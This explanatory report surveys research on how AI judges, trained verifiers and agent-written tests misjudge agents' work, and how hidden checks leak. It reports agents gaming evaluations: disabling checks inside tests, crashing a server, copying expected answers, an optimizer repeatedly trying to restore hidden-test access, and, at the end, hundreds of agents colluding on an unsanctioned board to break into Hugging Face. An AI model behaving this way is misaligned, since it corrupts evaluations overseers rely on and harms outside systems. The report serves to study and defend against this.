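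Another response is to withhold the agent's trajectory from the verifier. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) cites the R2E-Gym finding as the reason for scoring only the final patch. In its system, one agent explores the repository and writes a weighted checklist for the task, and a language model then marks each patch against it. When the checklist was used to choose among 16 attempts by Qwen3-32B, 40.6% of tasks were solved, compared with 37.1% for a judge that saw only the task and the patch. But withholding the trajectory removes useful evidence as well as misleading evidence. In R2E-Gym's comparison, the share of tasks solved was five percentage points lower with the patch-only verifier than with the one that saw everything.

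### Learning the tests' mistakes

Even a verifier that ignored tone could learn the wrong target, because its training labels record only whether the tests passed. The seaborn task described earlier had a test that didn't include data with a missing value in just one input. If a verifier is trained on such a task, patches that pass the test but fail on that kind of data are labeled correct.

More data will not fix the errors in test-based labels, because they are systematic. Every patch with the same fault gets the same wrong label, so additional examples reinforce the mistake. A verifier that predicted the labels perfectly would pass every wrong patch that the tests pass.

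The problem affects SWE-Gym, a common source of trajectories for training verifiers. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited it by having language models from two families look for wrong patches among those that had passed the tests, without seeing the tests or the reference fix. The team confirmed suspected errors with counterexamples and turned these into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. Two of the researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches flagged as wrong, without knowing the audit's verdict. One judged 10 of them incorrect and the other 12, so the audit probably overcounts somewhat, but most of the gaps it found in the tests look real.

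Standard evaluations are poorly suited to detecting blind spots that a verifier inherits from its training. Developers usually measure coding verifiers on SWE-bench Verified, whose tests have similar gaps, so a verifier scores higher for repeating those tests' mistakes than for catching them.

Disagreements between a verifier and the tests are worth reading. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on their checklists. A GPT-5 reviewer classed 54% of the checklists' objections as useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an untested edge case. It classed the other 46% as of little use, for instance because the checklist required one particular fix. These ratings come from a language model with its own biases, but they suggest that neither the tests nor the checklists should be trusted automatically.

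### Why picking the best attempt proves little

Developers often evaluate a trained verifier by letting it choose among several attempts at each task and counting how many tasks the chosen attempts solve. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) argue in *SWE-RM* that this test is too narrow for a verifier that will serve as a training reward. They compared two verifiers that were almost equally good at choosing, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than verifier B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. When they used each as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B eventually collapsed.

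A verifier can pick the correct attempt within each task and still give scores that are unreliable across tasks. Suppose it scores two attempts at each of two tasks. On the task that looks easy, it gives the correct attempt 0.95 and the wrong one 0.90. On the other, it gives the correct attempt 0.30 and the wrong one 0.20. It picks the correct attempt both times, but any cutoff low enough to pass both correct attempts also passes the wrong one that scored 0.90. Across the two tasks, the correct attempt outscores the wrong one in three of the four possible pairs, an AUC of 0.75.

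A verifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often attempts are correct. For example, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between the scores and the actual share of correct attempts. A poorly calibrated verifier can still choose well among attempts at the same task, because that choice depends only on the order of their scores. But poor calibration can cause errors in a system that accepts every attempt above 0.9 or trains an agent on the scores.

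Judging a verifier only by how well it chooses among attempts can favor one with much less reliable scores, as Shum and colleagues found when they varied the mix of successful and failed trajectories in the training data. Training on one success for every four failures produced the best choices among attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, solving 71.8% of tasks, but the verifier's calibration error was 0.299. Training on two successes for every failure solved 71.0% of tasks, with a calibration error of 0.121.

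The amount of training data also matters. Verifiers trained on fewer than about 5,000 trajectories sometimes made worse choices when given more attempts. Shum and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar trajectories, which are more likely to appear in a larger pool. If a single wrong attempt gets an inflated score, the verifier can pick it over a correct one. With 500 training examples, the calibration error was 0.481, about seven times as high as with 100,000.

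The evidence for a link to failed training comes from only one pair of early verifiers. They differed in both AUC and calibration, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the collapse. There is better support for the narrower claim that how well a verifier chooses is a poor guide to how good its scores are.

### Judges that agree too readily

A prompted AI judge can be much too lenient even though it has no test labels to imitate. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had a range of models judge about 1,300 trajectories from two benchmarks. Agents succeeded on 47% of the VisualWebArena tasks, which use shopping, classified-ad and forum websites, and on 22% of the OSWorld tasks, which use desktop software.

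Each judge saw the agent's actions and screenshots and rated the run a success, a partial success or a failure. Only a success counted as a pass. The researchers fixed clear errors in the VisualWebArena scripts, then compared the judges' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' scripts. The judges passed between 22% and 66% of the failed runs, a tendency Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias.

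The researchers removed the agents' written text from the judges' input, so confident language from the agent cannot explain this bias. The bias persisted when the judge and the agent came from different model families, which suggests that judges may share some errors. It was worse for weaker judges and stronger agents. The judges often wrote reasoning that justified the flawed run. In one case, a judge approved an answer that nothing in the trajectory supported.

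Several standard fixes did little to stop judges from passing failed runs. On VisualWebArena, a judge that reasoned step by step passed 53% of them, and taking the majority of several verdicts lowered this only to 52%. Voting helps when a judge is right more often than not, but on failed runs a single verdict was right only 48% of the time. Limiting the judge to "success" or "failure" raised the share of failed runs it passed to 64%. Evaluation criteria written for the benchmark lowered it to 47%.

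Andrade and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. The model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then judges the full trajectory using that description. For a request to buy the cheapest item of some kind, the description might include sorting the results by price, so a run that buys the first result without sorting would look incomplete. According to the researchers, the model has information about what good work looks like but fails to use it when given a finished attempt, which it rationalizes instead.

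The gain varied by model. The table converts the study's results into error rates:

| Judge | False positive rate, before → after | False negative rate, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% → 49% | 4% → 10% | 55% → 65% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% → 35% | 4% → 8% | 60% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% → 24% | 6% → 12% | 68% → 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% → 22% | 10% → 13% | 74% → 81% |
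| GPT-5 | 22% → 13% | 14% → 15% | 81% → 86% |

GPT-4.1 Mini had the largest gains, 25 points in detecting failures and 14 points in accuracy. About 40% of all runs had succeeded, so before the change roughly half of the work it passed was flawed. It did recognize 96% of successful runs, which would look excellent if reported alone.

Every judge in the table also rejected more successful runs after the change. Some of these rejections occur because the judge and the benchmark's script define success differently. If an agent buys the first item it finds and that item happens to be the cheapest, the script passes the run, but the two-step judge may reject it because the agent never compared prices. Which verdict is more useful might depend on whether the user wants a particular purchase made or wants an agent they can trust with the next one.

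The stricter, two-step judge also helped agents more during their tasks. The VisualWebArena agent succeeded 45% of the time on its own, 46% when the ordinary judge could tell it to reconsider, and 54% when the two-step judge could. Andrade and colleagues also tested both judges on a simulated robot arm that had to assemble a stand and hang a tool on it. The arm completed the whole task in 24% of runs on its own, 16% with the ordinary judge, and 32% with the two-step judge.

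### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Developers can train a judge to be more accurate by rewarding it whenever its verdict matches a trusted label. But there are so few possible verdicts that a judge can often be rewarded for guessing. If it chooses between two responses at random, it is rewarded half the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came with the lucky guess.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges' explanations with critiques written by people to measure how often the judges made the correct choice but gave a flawed explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 26.1% of its correct choices, and a 7-billion-parameter judge in 44.2%. On mathematics problems, where the right answer is much harder to guess, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. The figures for the judges may be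 somewhat high, because an explanation would count as flawed if it named a real fault that the human critic did not mention.

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict can also teach it to invent faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's initial reward was one minus the distance between its score and an expert's. If a proof deserves a 0 because step three divides by zero, a verifier that scores it 0 but cites a nonexistent error in step five still gets the full reward.

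Their response was to grade the reasons as well, which they call meta-verification. Experts rated a sample of the verifier's analyses according to whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. The team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, and then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

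The format term is 1 if the answer has the required form and 0 otherwise. If the meta-verifier finds the complaint about step five baseless and rates it 0, the whole reward is now 0. A verifier that finds the real error but scores the proof 0.5 still gets half the reward.

Meta-verification raised the average rating of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 but didn't change the accuracy of its scores. Better analyses are still useful when another model has to repair the proof, since an invented fault can lead that model to change the wrong part. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, which the verifier had just been trained to satisfy. Some of the improvement could therefore be overfitting to the meta-verifier, and new expert ratings would be better evidence.

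Shao and colleagues later used the same idea to label new proofs. They generated many analyses of each proof and accepted a reported fault only if most meta-verifications confirmed it. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a valid fault, it received full marks. This process entirely replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that the labels it checked agreed well with expert judgments.

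Grading a judge's reasons requires a reliable grader. Wang, Wang and colleagues asked models whether a judge's critique was correct, using 49 examples they had labeled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique, accuracy rose to 92% and 86%, respectively. The sample is small, but the large difference suggests that an untrained model with no reference makes a poor meta-verifier.

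*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids a second model by training the verifier to give reasons that a simple rule can grade. The verifier decides whether an image matches its description and, if it doesn't, draws a box around the error. The reward depends on how much this box overlaps with a reference box, so persuasive writing doesn't increase it. Training with boxes worked as well as training with written explanations, scoring 0.671 and 0.670 respectively on a visual verification benchmark. But the box can be in the right place even if the verifier has misidentified what is wrong there.

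Zhang and colleagues also found that when the rewards for verdict and reason are multiplied, a verifier that gets the verdict wrong receives no credit for its box, so a weak verifier gets little practice at locating errors. Training the two skills on separate copies of the data raised the score to 0.680. The total gain was modest, since the model had started at 0.654, and its score on maze tasks fell from 0.420 to 0.380.

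### Verifiers that mostly reject correct work

Leniency is common but far from universal. Gupta and Joshi's survey found that model-based verifiers generally lean toward accepting, and it names AceMath-7B-RM, a trained verifier for mathematics, as an exception. The measurement comes from El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, who estimated the error rates of three publicly available verifiers:

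| Trained verifier | Task | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AceMath-7B-RM | School mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | School mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 53% | 23.3% |

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 200 of them correct, AceMath would pass about 122 correct outputs and 16 wrong ones, so 12% of the accepted work would be flawed. RM-Mistral would pass about 153 correct outputs and 424 wrong ones, so 73% would be flawed. AceMath's main drawback is that it would reject about 78 correct outputs.

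The 2.0% may be too favorable. El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions, and their wrong programs by inserting bugs. A solution with an altered number often contradicts itself, which makes it easier to catch than a coherent solution based on a misreading of the problem. The balance between the two error rates also depends on the cutoff the researchers chose for turning each verifier's continuous score into a pass or a rejection. With a lower cutoff, AceMath would have passed more correct answers and more wrong ones.

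Better training can lower both of a verifier's error rates at once, which moving the cutoff cannot do. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compared two versions of a verifier on the same set of code repairs. The version trained on examples passed 27.0% of the incorrect repairs. After reinforcement learning, the verifier passed only 12.6% of them and accepted more of the correct ones. With the improved verifier, an otherwise unchanged system resolved 36.5% of issues, up from 31.9%.

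## What goes wrong when an agent writes the checks for its own work?

An agent that writes its own checks can pass flawed work or reject correct work. If it revises its tests along with its work, the tests come to contain the same mistakes and so fail to catch them. If it writes a verifier before anyone has attempted the task, the verifier often rejects correct work because it requires details that the task leaves open.

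Agents often write tests for their own work even when nobody asks them to. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a test file in 83.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, where tests were optional.

### Editing a program and its tests together

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents two files to edit, one with a weak program for playing an Atari game and one with tests for that program. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the current code and the results of its own tests, then rewrote both files. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1, usually the share of tests passed.

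The researchers separately measured how well the final program played over 30 complete games. These games included changes the agent never saw, such as a controller that sometimes repeats the previous move. The agent received none of the results.

Seven models each produced one program for each of five games. All 35 programs ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 played worse than random. GPT-5.5 gave its Seaquest program a perfect self-score, but the program scored no points, compared with about 68 for random play. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that lost every point. Random play in Pong does barely better than that, so these six were only slightly worse than random, but they all had self-scores of at least 0.83.

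A high self-score may be accurate, but it measures only how the program did on tests that the agent chose. The greater worry is that the score can stay the same while the program gets much worse. In one run on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached an average of 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. The agent twice found a good strategy and then overwrote it, yet it passed close to 100% of its own tests throughout.

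An agent can write checks that pass its own flawed work without intending to cheat. Suppose it writes a Breakout program on the assumption that the paddle always moves exactly as commanded. If it bases its tests on the same assumption, they will pass, but the program will still miss the ball when the controller repeats a move.

Guo and colleagues tested two remedies on Breakout with six models, and neither worked reliably. The first forbade the agent to weaken its tests, allowing only edits that made them stricter. The second required the program to beat a trivial baseline. Under each rule, four of the six models ended with worse programs than they had produced with no rule. There were only three runs per model and the results varied a lot, so this doesn't show that the rules do harm. An agent can follow the first rule by adding tests that don't cover the situations that matter, and a program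 can beat a trivial baseline while playing much worse than its previous version.

### The limit on what an agent's evidence can show

Guo and colleagues also state a limit on any rule that accepts or rejects edits using only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the probability that the rule rejects a sound edit, and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

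Here $P_+$ is the distribution of the visible evidence when the edit is sound, and $P_-$ is its distribution when the edit makes the program worse. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the evidence has the same distribution in both cases and 1 if the evidence always distinguishes them. The more alike sound and harmful edits look in the visible evidence, the more mistakes any rule must make.

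The rule accepts sound edits with probability 1 − α and harmful ones with probability β. The difference between these probabilities, 1 − α − β, is Youden's J. Because acceptance is a single event, J can't exceed TV for any such rule.

Suppose that all the agent's tests pass after 95% of sound edits and after 85% of harmful ones, and that there is no other evidence to judge the edits by. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.10, so the false rejection and false acceptance rates must add up to at least 90%. Accepting an edit whenever all the tests pass reaches that minimum, with 5% false rejections and 85% false acceptances. Accepting every edit gives 0% and 100%, for a total of 100%. Asking the agent to think harder about the same test results can't get the total below 90%.

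New evidence can lower the sum of the two error rates. If a hidden test passes after 90% of sound edits but only 30% of harmful ones, a rule that uses it can bring the sum down to 40% or less. Self-written tests can still be useful under the bound, because tests that reliably fail after harmful edits would make TV large. Experiments are needed to measure how large TV is in practice.

### A hidden audit that returns one bit

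The proposed remedy is called SEAL, for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent keeps its own tests for debugging, but they no longer decide whether an edit is accepted. Instead, the harness plays the current program and the proposed replacement on a fixed set of hidden games. If their average scores are $b$ and $c$, the harness accepts the replacement when

$$c \ge b - \delta, \qquad \delta = \max(\delta_{\min}, \rho\,|b|)$$

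The slack δ allows small drops in score. With ρ set at 10% and a minimum slack of 1, for example, a program that scores 18 can replace one that scores 20, but a program that scores 17 cannot. After a rejection, the harness restores the previous version of both files. The agent learns only whether the harness accepted its edit.

On Breakout, all six models ended with better programs under SEAL than with no protection. Gemini-3-Flash improved the most, from 7.9 points to 30.0. SEAL also did better in nine of 12 pairings of a model with another game, and tied in two. Both ties were in Pong, where the programs still lost every point. An audit can protect a good program the agent has already found, but it doesn't help much with finding one.

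To test whether secrecy mattered, Guo and colleagues ran a version that also told the agent the audit scores after a rejection. Five of the six models did better when the scores were hidden, and the other tied. The largest difference was for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which averaged 35.1 points with the scores hidden and 12.7 with them revealed. Each average comes from only three runs, and the runs with hidden scores spanned about 52 points, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The consistent direction across models is better evidence that secrecy helps. A numerical score gives the agent something to optimize, and after several rounds it can start fitting its program to the audit.

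It is less clear how much of SEAL's benefit comes from keeping the audit outside the agent's control. In a smaller comparison, four models each made the same number of proposals under every condition. The average score was 7.7 with no protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A third condition, which used the agent's own tests as the gate and restored the old version after a rejection, scored 13.9, about four-fifths of SEAL's improvement. Most of the gain in this comparison seems to come from being able to restore the old version. In the larger Breakout comparison, the gate based on self-written tests did much worse than SEAL, but the number of proposals differed across conditions.

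The audit can also be wrong. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SEAL accepted an edit that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while true performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later proposals, so true performance never returned to 17.6. A small set of hidden games can rank two programs in the wrong order, and SEAL then keeps the worse one.

### Verifiers written before any attempt

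In the experiments above, the agent could always see its own program when it wrote the tests. *VerifierBench* instead gives an agent the instruction and environment that someone solving the task would get, without a program, and asks it to write a verifier to judge other agents' solutions. The researchers then run the verifier on a hidden set of 1,566 correct and 3,427 wrong solutions across 222 tasks. The correct ones include reformatted versions of the reference solution and different ways of doing the task. An audit procedure called Verifier4Verifier screened the labels.

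The 19 models' verifiers accepted between 21% and 70% of correct solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of wrong ones. Every model was better at rejecting wrong work than at accepting correct work. J ranged from 0.11 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini to 0.62 for GPT-6 Astra. The averages across models depend heavily on the kind of task:

| What the verifier checks | Tasks | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected |
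|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Which tools the agent called, and how | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| The actions taken or the resulting state | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| A code patch | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

Even here, not every model was strict. On the tool-call tasks, eight of the 19 were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones.

Most of the false rejections come from verifiers that reject every solution they receive. In records for nine of the models, these verifiers accounted for 88% to 96% of false rejections. Such a verifier catches every wrong solution to its task, which makes the model's rejection rate look good, but the verifier's J is 0.

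Verifiers that reject everything can make a whole batch look strict. In a separate batch of 222 verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra, 75 rejected every solution. Together, the 222 accepted 64% of correct solutions and rejected 95% of wrong ones. The other 147 alone accepted about 97% of correct solutions and rejected about 92% of wrong ones. So the model mostly wrote either good verifiers, which were slightly lenient, or useless ones.

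GPT-6 Astra made one small mistake in a verifier for a credit-card task, and the verifier rejected all nine correct solutions as a result. In the task, a bank's service agent has to submit a card application for a customer and record why an account was closed. The agent may look up the customer's dispute history, which changes nothing in the bank's records, but GPT-6 Astra left this lookup off the verifier's list of permitted tools. When a correct run included the lookup, the verifier treated it as an unrelated change and rejected the run without replaying it.

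GPT-6 Astra had tried to test the verifier on a correct sample solution of its own, but it had already used the 20 executions allowed for the task, so the replay couldn't run and the verifier returned a fail. The model submitted the verifier anyway and acknowledged that the testing was incomplete. Even a successful test would have missed the problem, because the sample solution didn't include the lookup either.

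*VerifierBench* traces 16 faulty verifiers to requirements that the task did not contain. For eight of them, the agent never saw the verifier pass a correct solution. One of these verifiers had to find an order with three office items, but its keyword list included "headset" and not "headphones", so it counted two items and rejected all nine correct solutions.

In the other eight cases, the agent did run successful tests, but only on solutions that happened to meet the unnecessary requirement. In a Django task, a verifier rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, although the reference fix changes one. The agent's sample fix was in a different file, so it passed, and more samples in that different file would have passed too. A second verifier for the same task allowed changes to `__init__.py` and still rejected all ten wrong patches, so the restriction wasn't needed to catch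 them. The researchers picked these 16 cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common each mistake is.

More reasoning did not help much. In one harness, raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from low to high barely changed J, but increased the number of tasks on which it ran out of executions from 4 to 77 out of 127. Extra reasoning helps little if the agent uses up its executions exploring and has none left to run the finished verifier.

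### What agents catch in their own finished work

Most agents finish a task, run a few checks and decide whether to stop, without evolving a program over many rounds or writing verifiers for others. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, using ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

For each run, three language models read the trajectory and located the point where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers replayed the run up to that point in a fresh environment and graded the result with the benchmark's official tests. They could then compare the true grade with the results of the agent's next round of checks.

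The agents checked their work in 99.5% of these runs. When a check showed an error, the solution really was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks exposed only 61% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only about half of the exposed errors.

As a result, a clean check was weak evidence. On average, 32% of first solutions were correct. Out of 1,000 of them, the agents' checks would pass about 288 of the 319 correct solutions and about 263 of the 681 wrong ones, so nearly half of the work that passed would be wrong. Results for a weak and a strong model show how the numbers move:

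| Model | First solutions correct | Wrong solutions detected | Passed solutions that were correct | Detected errors repaired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
| Average of ten models | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% |

GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its own errors than the much weaker Qwen model did of its own, perhaps because the errors GPT-5.5 still makes are harder to notice. When a check found no errors, the work was more likely to be correct if it came from GPT-5.5, mainly because more of GPT-5.5's work was correct to begin with.

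The detection rate may overstate what agents notice, because the judges counted an error as exposed if a check's output showed it, even if the agent overlooked it at first. But the rate covers only the first round of checks, and an agent could catch more errors later. The judges also made mistakes. In a sample of 20 trajectories, they matched human labels 77% to 87% of the time.

### Why the errors run in opposite directions

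The best explanation for the difference is the information the agent has when it writes the check. If a self-written test fails, the agent can change either the work or the test. It bases either change on its own reading of the request, so a misreading can remain in both the work and the test. After several rounds, few tests that contradict the work are left, and the rest pass whether or not the work is correct.

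An agent that writes a verifier before any work exists has no solution to agree with, so it has to imagine one. It can easily turn incidental features of that imagined solution, such as which file the fix is in, into requirements. The verifier then rejects correct solutions that lack those features. It can still look good at catching errors because it also rejects wrong solutions, often for the same irrelevant reason.

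*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studied agent-written tests in two settings on one benchmark of coding requests. When agents wrote test suites from the specification alone, a correct human implementation passed only 30% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. The suites rejected between 13% and 84% of wrong implementations, though these came from only 7 to 20 projects per model. When agents instead tested code they had just written, they declared the request done once their tests passed, and those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Both results come from the same benchmark, so different kinds of task are unlikely to explain the contrast. But the comparison isn't a controlled test of timing, which would require the same agent to write tests for the same request before and after attempting it.

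The second pattern is stronger when agents build on their own work. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents extend software features in stages, each on top of the agent's own earlier code. Nearly three-quarters of the stages ended with a passing self-written test, but only 52.7% of those met the new requirements according to the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The last self-written test passed on about 77% of correct stages and 70% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.07. By Guo and colleagues' bound, any rule based only on whether this test passed would have error rates adding up to at least 93%.

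Tests that cover every requirement can still miss errors, because a test can target the right behavior but contain the wrong expected result. In 239 stages that started from sound code, the agent's tests exercised every acceptance criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. More than half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification.

*FeatureArc* also found that 45% of the stages that ended on a failing self-written test were in fact correct. This need not contradict Luo and colleagues' finding that agents' alarms are usually right, because they looked at the first check of a new solution, whereas *FeatureArc* looked at the last test before the agent stopped. By that point, the agent has usually fixed the failures it believed. Agents dismissed 87.5% of the remaining failures as unrelated or already present, but they had run the same test on the original code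 to check in only 7% of those cases.

First checks may also be more reliable because many of them use tools that the agent did not write. In one Terminal-Bench task, where an agent had to complete a mathematical proof, the proof compiler rejected the first version and identified the faulty line, which the agent then fixed. The compiler's result did not depend on how the agent had understood the proof. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about larger programs. In one project, every agent-written test passed although the program could at first build little more than a simple C program. The researchers discovered the missing features when they used it to build real software.

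Tests that an agent writes can still improve its work. *TDD-Agent* (2026), a system that refines code and tests together, consistently outperformed its baselines, and its tests improved along with its code. Many of its remaining failures, however, were defects that the tests did not expose. Basing tests on a written specification can also help. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), tests tied to a specification's rules beat the comparison tests by an average of 31 percentage points across 18 tasks. The core tasks were small functions whose everyday description left out an edge case, so part of the benefit probably came from the extra information in the specification.

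The opposite fault is fitting a verifier to one solution, which an evaluation can't detect if it includes only that solution. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) therefore scores agent-written checks on valid implementations that differ from the reference wherever the specification leaves a choice.

Whether a false pass or a false rejection is worse depends on what happens after the verdict. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected correct submissions by two models, about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the work correct. False passes did more harm, because later requests built on the mistake and failed about twice as often. Agents completed 51% of 20-request projects on their own and 59% when an outside check told them after each failed request only that verification had failed. But when a verifier selects training data, a wrongly rejected solution may not get a second try, and a verifier that rejects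 everything removes every correct solution to its task.

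## How do hidden checks leak, and what does a leak do?

Hidden checks leak through direct access, feedback and repeated use. With direct access, an agent finds the answer file, the test code or a published solution. With feedback, scores and explanations gradually reveal what the grader rewards. Repeated use can leak the checks without any misconduct, because developers who use the same checks to choose the best of many candidates partly choose the one those checks happen to favor.

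After a hidden check leaks, passing it is weaker evidence of good work. In audits of direct access to hidden checks, leaks usually raised scores by less than one percentage point, and by about five in the worst case. Repeated use of the same checks can inflate scores more, and in one automated search it accounted for the entire apparent improvement.

### Answers within an agent's reach

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman reported the results in late 2025. Cybench is a set of security puzzles in which an agent must find a secret string called a flag. In at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs, the agent succeeded by finding the flag or a walkthrough on the internet. In at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs, the agent succeeded by looking up a newer version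 of the project.

The same review also found cheating that did not involve leaks. In 0.2% of the SWE-bench Verified logs, agents passed by disabling checks inside the tests. In 4.8% of the logs from an internal security benchmark, they crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. These agents took advantage of gaps in what the grader checked and did not need to know any answers.

To find these cases, CAISI gave AI reviewers each transcript along with the intended solution. The reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported the detections whose ratings averaged at least 5. CAISI presents the rates as lower bounds, and the search can miss cases.

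Agents built to search the open web come across benchmark material much more often. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, audited five such agents, using questions from benchmarks like BrowseComp, which require long searches for obscure facts. They counted a run as leaked only if its searches or page requests targeted benchmark-related sites and a language model confirmed that the returned content closely matched the question. They then blocked known benchmark pages and restricted access to local files:

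| Agent | Leaked runs | Accuracy on leaked runs, before → after safeguards | Overall accuracy, before → after safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |

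A leak inflates a score by roughly the share of leaked runs multiplied by the accuracy those runs lose once the leak is closed. For Agents-A1, that is 11.2% of 45.1 points, or about five points. Apodex-mini lost almost nothing because it could answer most of the leaked questions without the leak. The leakage rate alone therefore overstates the harm. The drop in overall accuracy is also fairer to compare with CAISI's figures, which count only runs that succeeded by cheating.

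Five points can still change a ranking. Agents-A1 was ahead of Glasseeker-9B, which scored 61.6%, before the safeguards and behind it afterwards. Pang and colleagues built Glasseeker-9B, so they had a stake in the result, and an outside replication would be useful.

Filters can't block an answer that a model learned in training. With no access to the web or local files, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions, while a group of open-weight models averaged 1.5%. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of knowledge stored in the newest models. Whether a model memorized the benchmark or learned the fact elsewhere, it can guess an answer and use the search only to confirm it, which is not the skill BrowseComp was meant to measure.

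Leaked answers are especially hard to catch when the grader compares the output with a reference, because a copied answer looks the same as a computed one. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the data company Scale AI in which an agent that operates a computer had to write two financial risk reports. The agent skipped the analysis, opened the file of expected answers and copied them word for word, and its work passed. The text of the reports was correct, so a stricter comparison would have passed them too. Only the trajectory showed the copying. This single case doesn't show how often agents do this.

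The scoring design can also make a leak more valuable. Another Scale task asked for a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck from a messy dataset. Most of the reward came from matching a set of expected files, and the grader scored the same figures in all three, so one leaked number could earn credit three times. Scale's remedy is to recompute the results from what the agent submitted, count repeated figures once and use the reference only as a secondary check.

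Another model can give a coding agent access to the hidden tests. In Chen, Xia and colleagues' *CoHARL* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a coding agent's harness while the agent was in training. The harness controls what text the agent sees, so a new version could show it the hidden tests. The researchers disabled access to the tests in the original harness and added a gate that rejected any proposed change in which it detected an attempt to restore that access.

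In a separate search, with the agent's model held fixed, the gate rejected all six proposals over six rounds for that reason, and the search produced no usable harness. In the main training run, the researchers inspected the code of the five harnesses the system had admitted and found no access to hidden tests. As Chen and colleagues point out, six proposals are too few to establish a general rate, and inspecting code does not rule out leaks through other channels. But the episode suggests that closing a path once may not be enough if an optimizer can keep rewriting the software around it.

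### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal answer keys. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that some agents also gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks.

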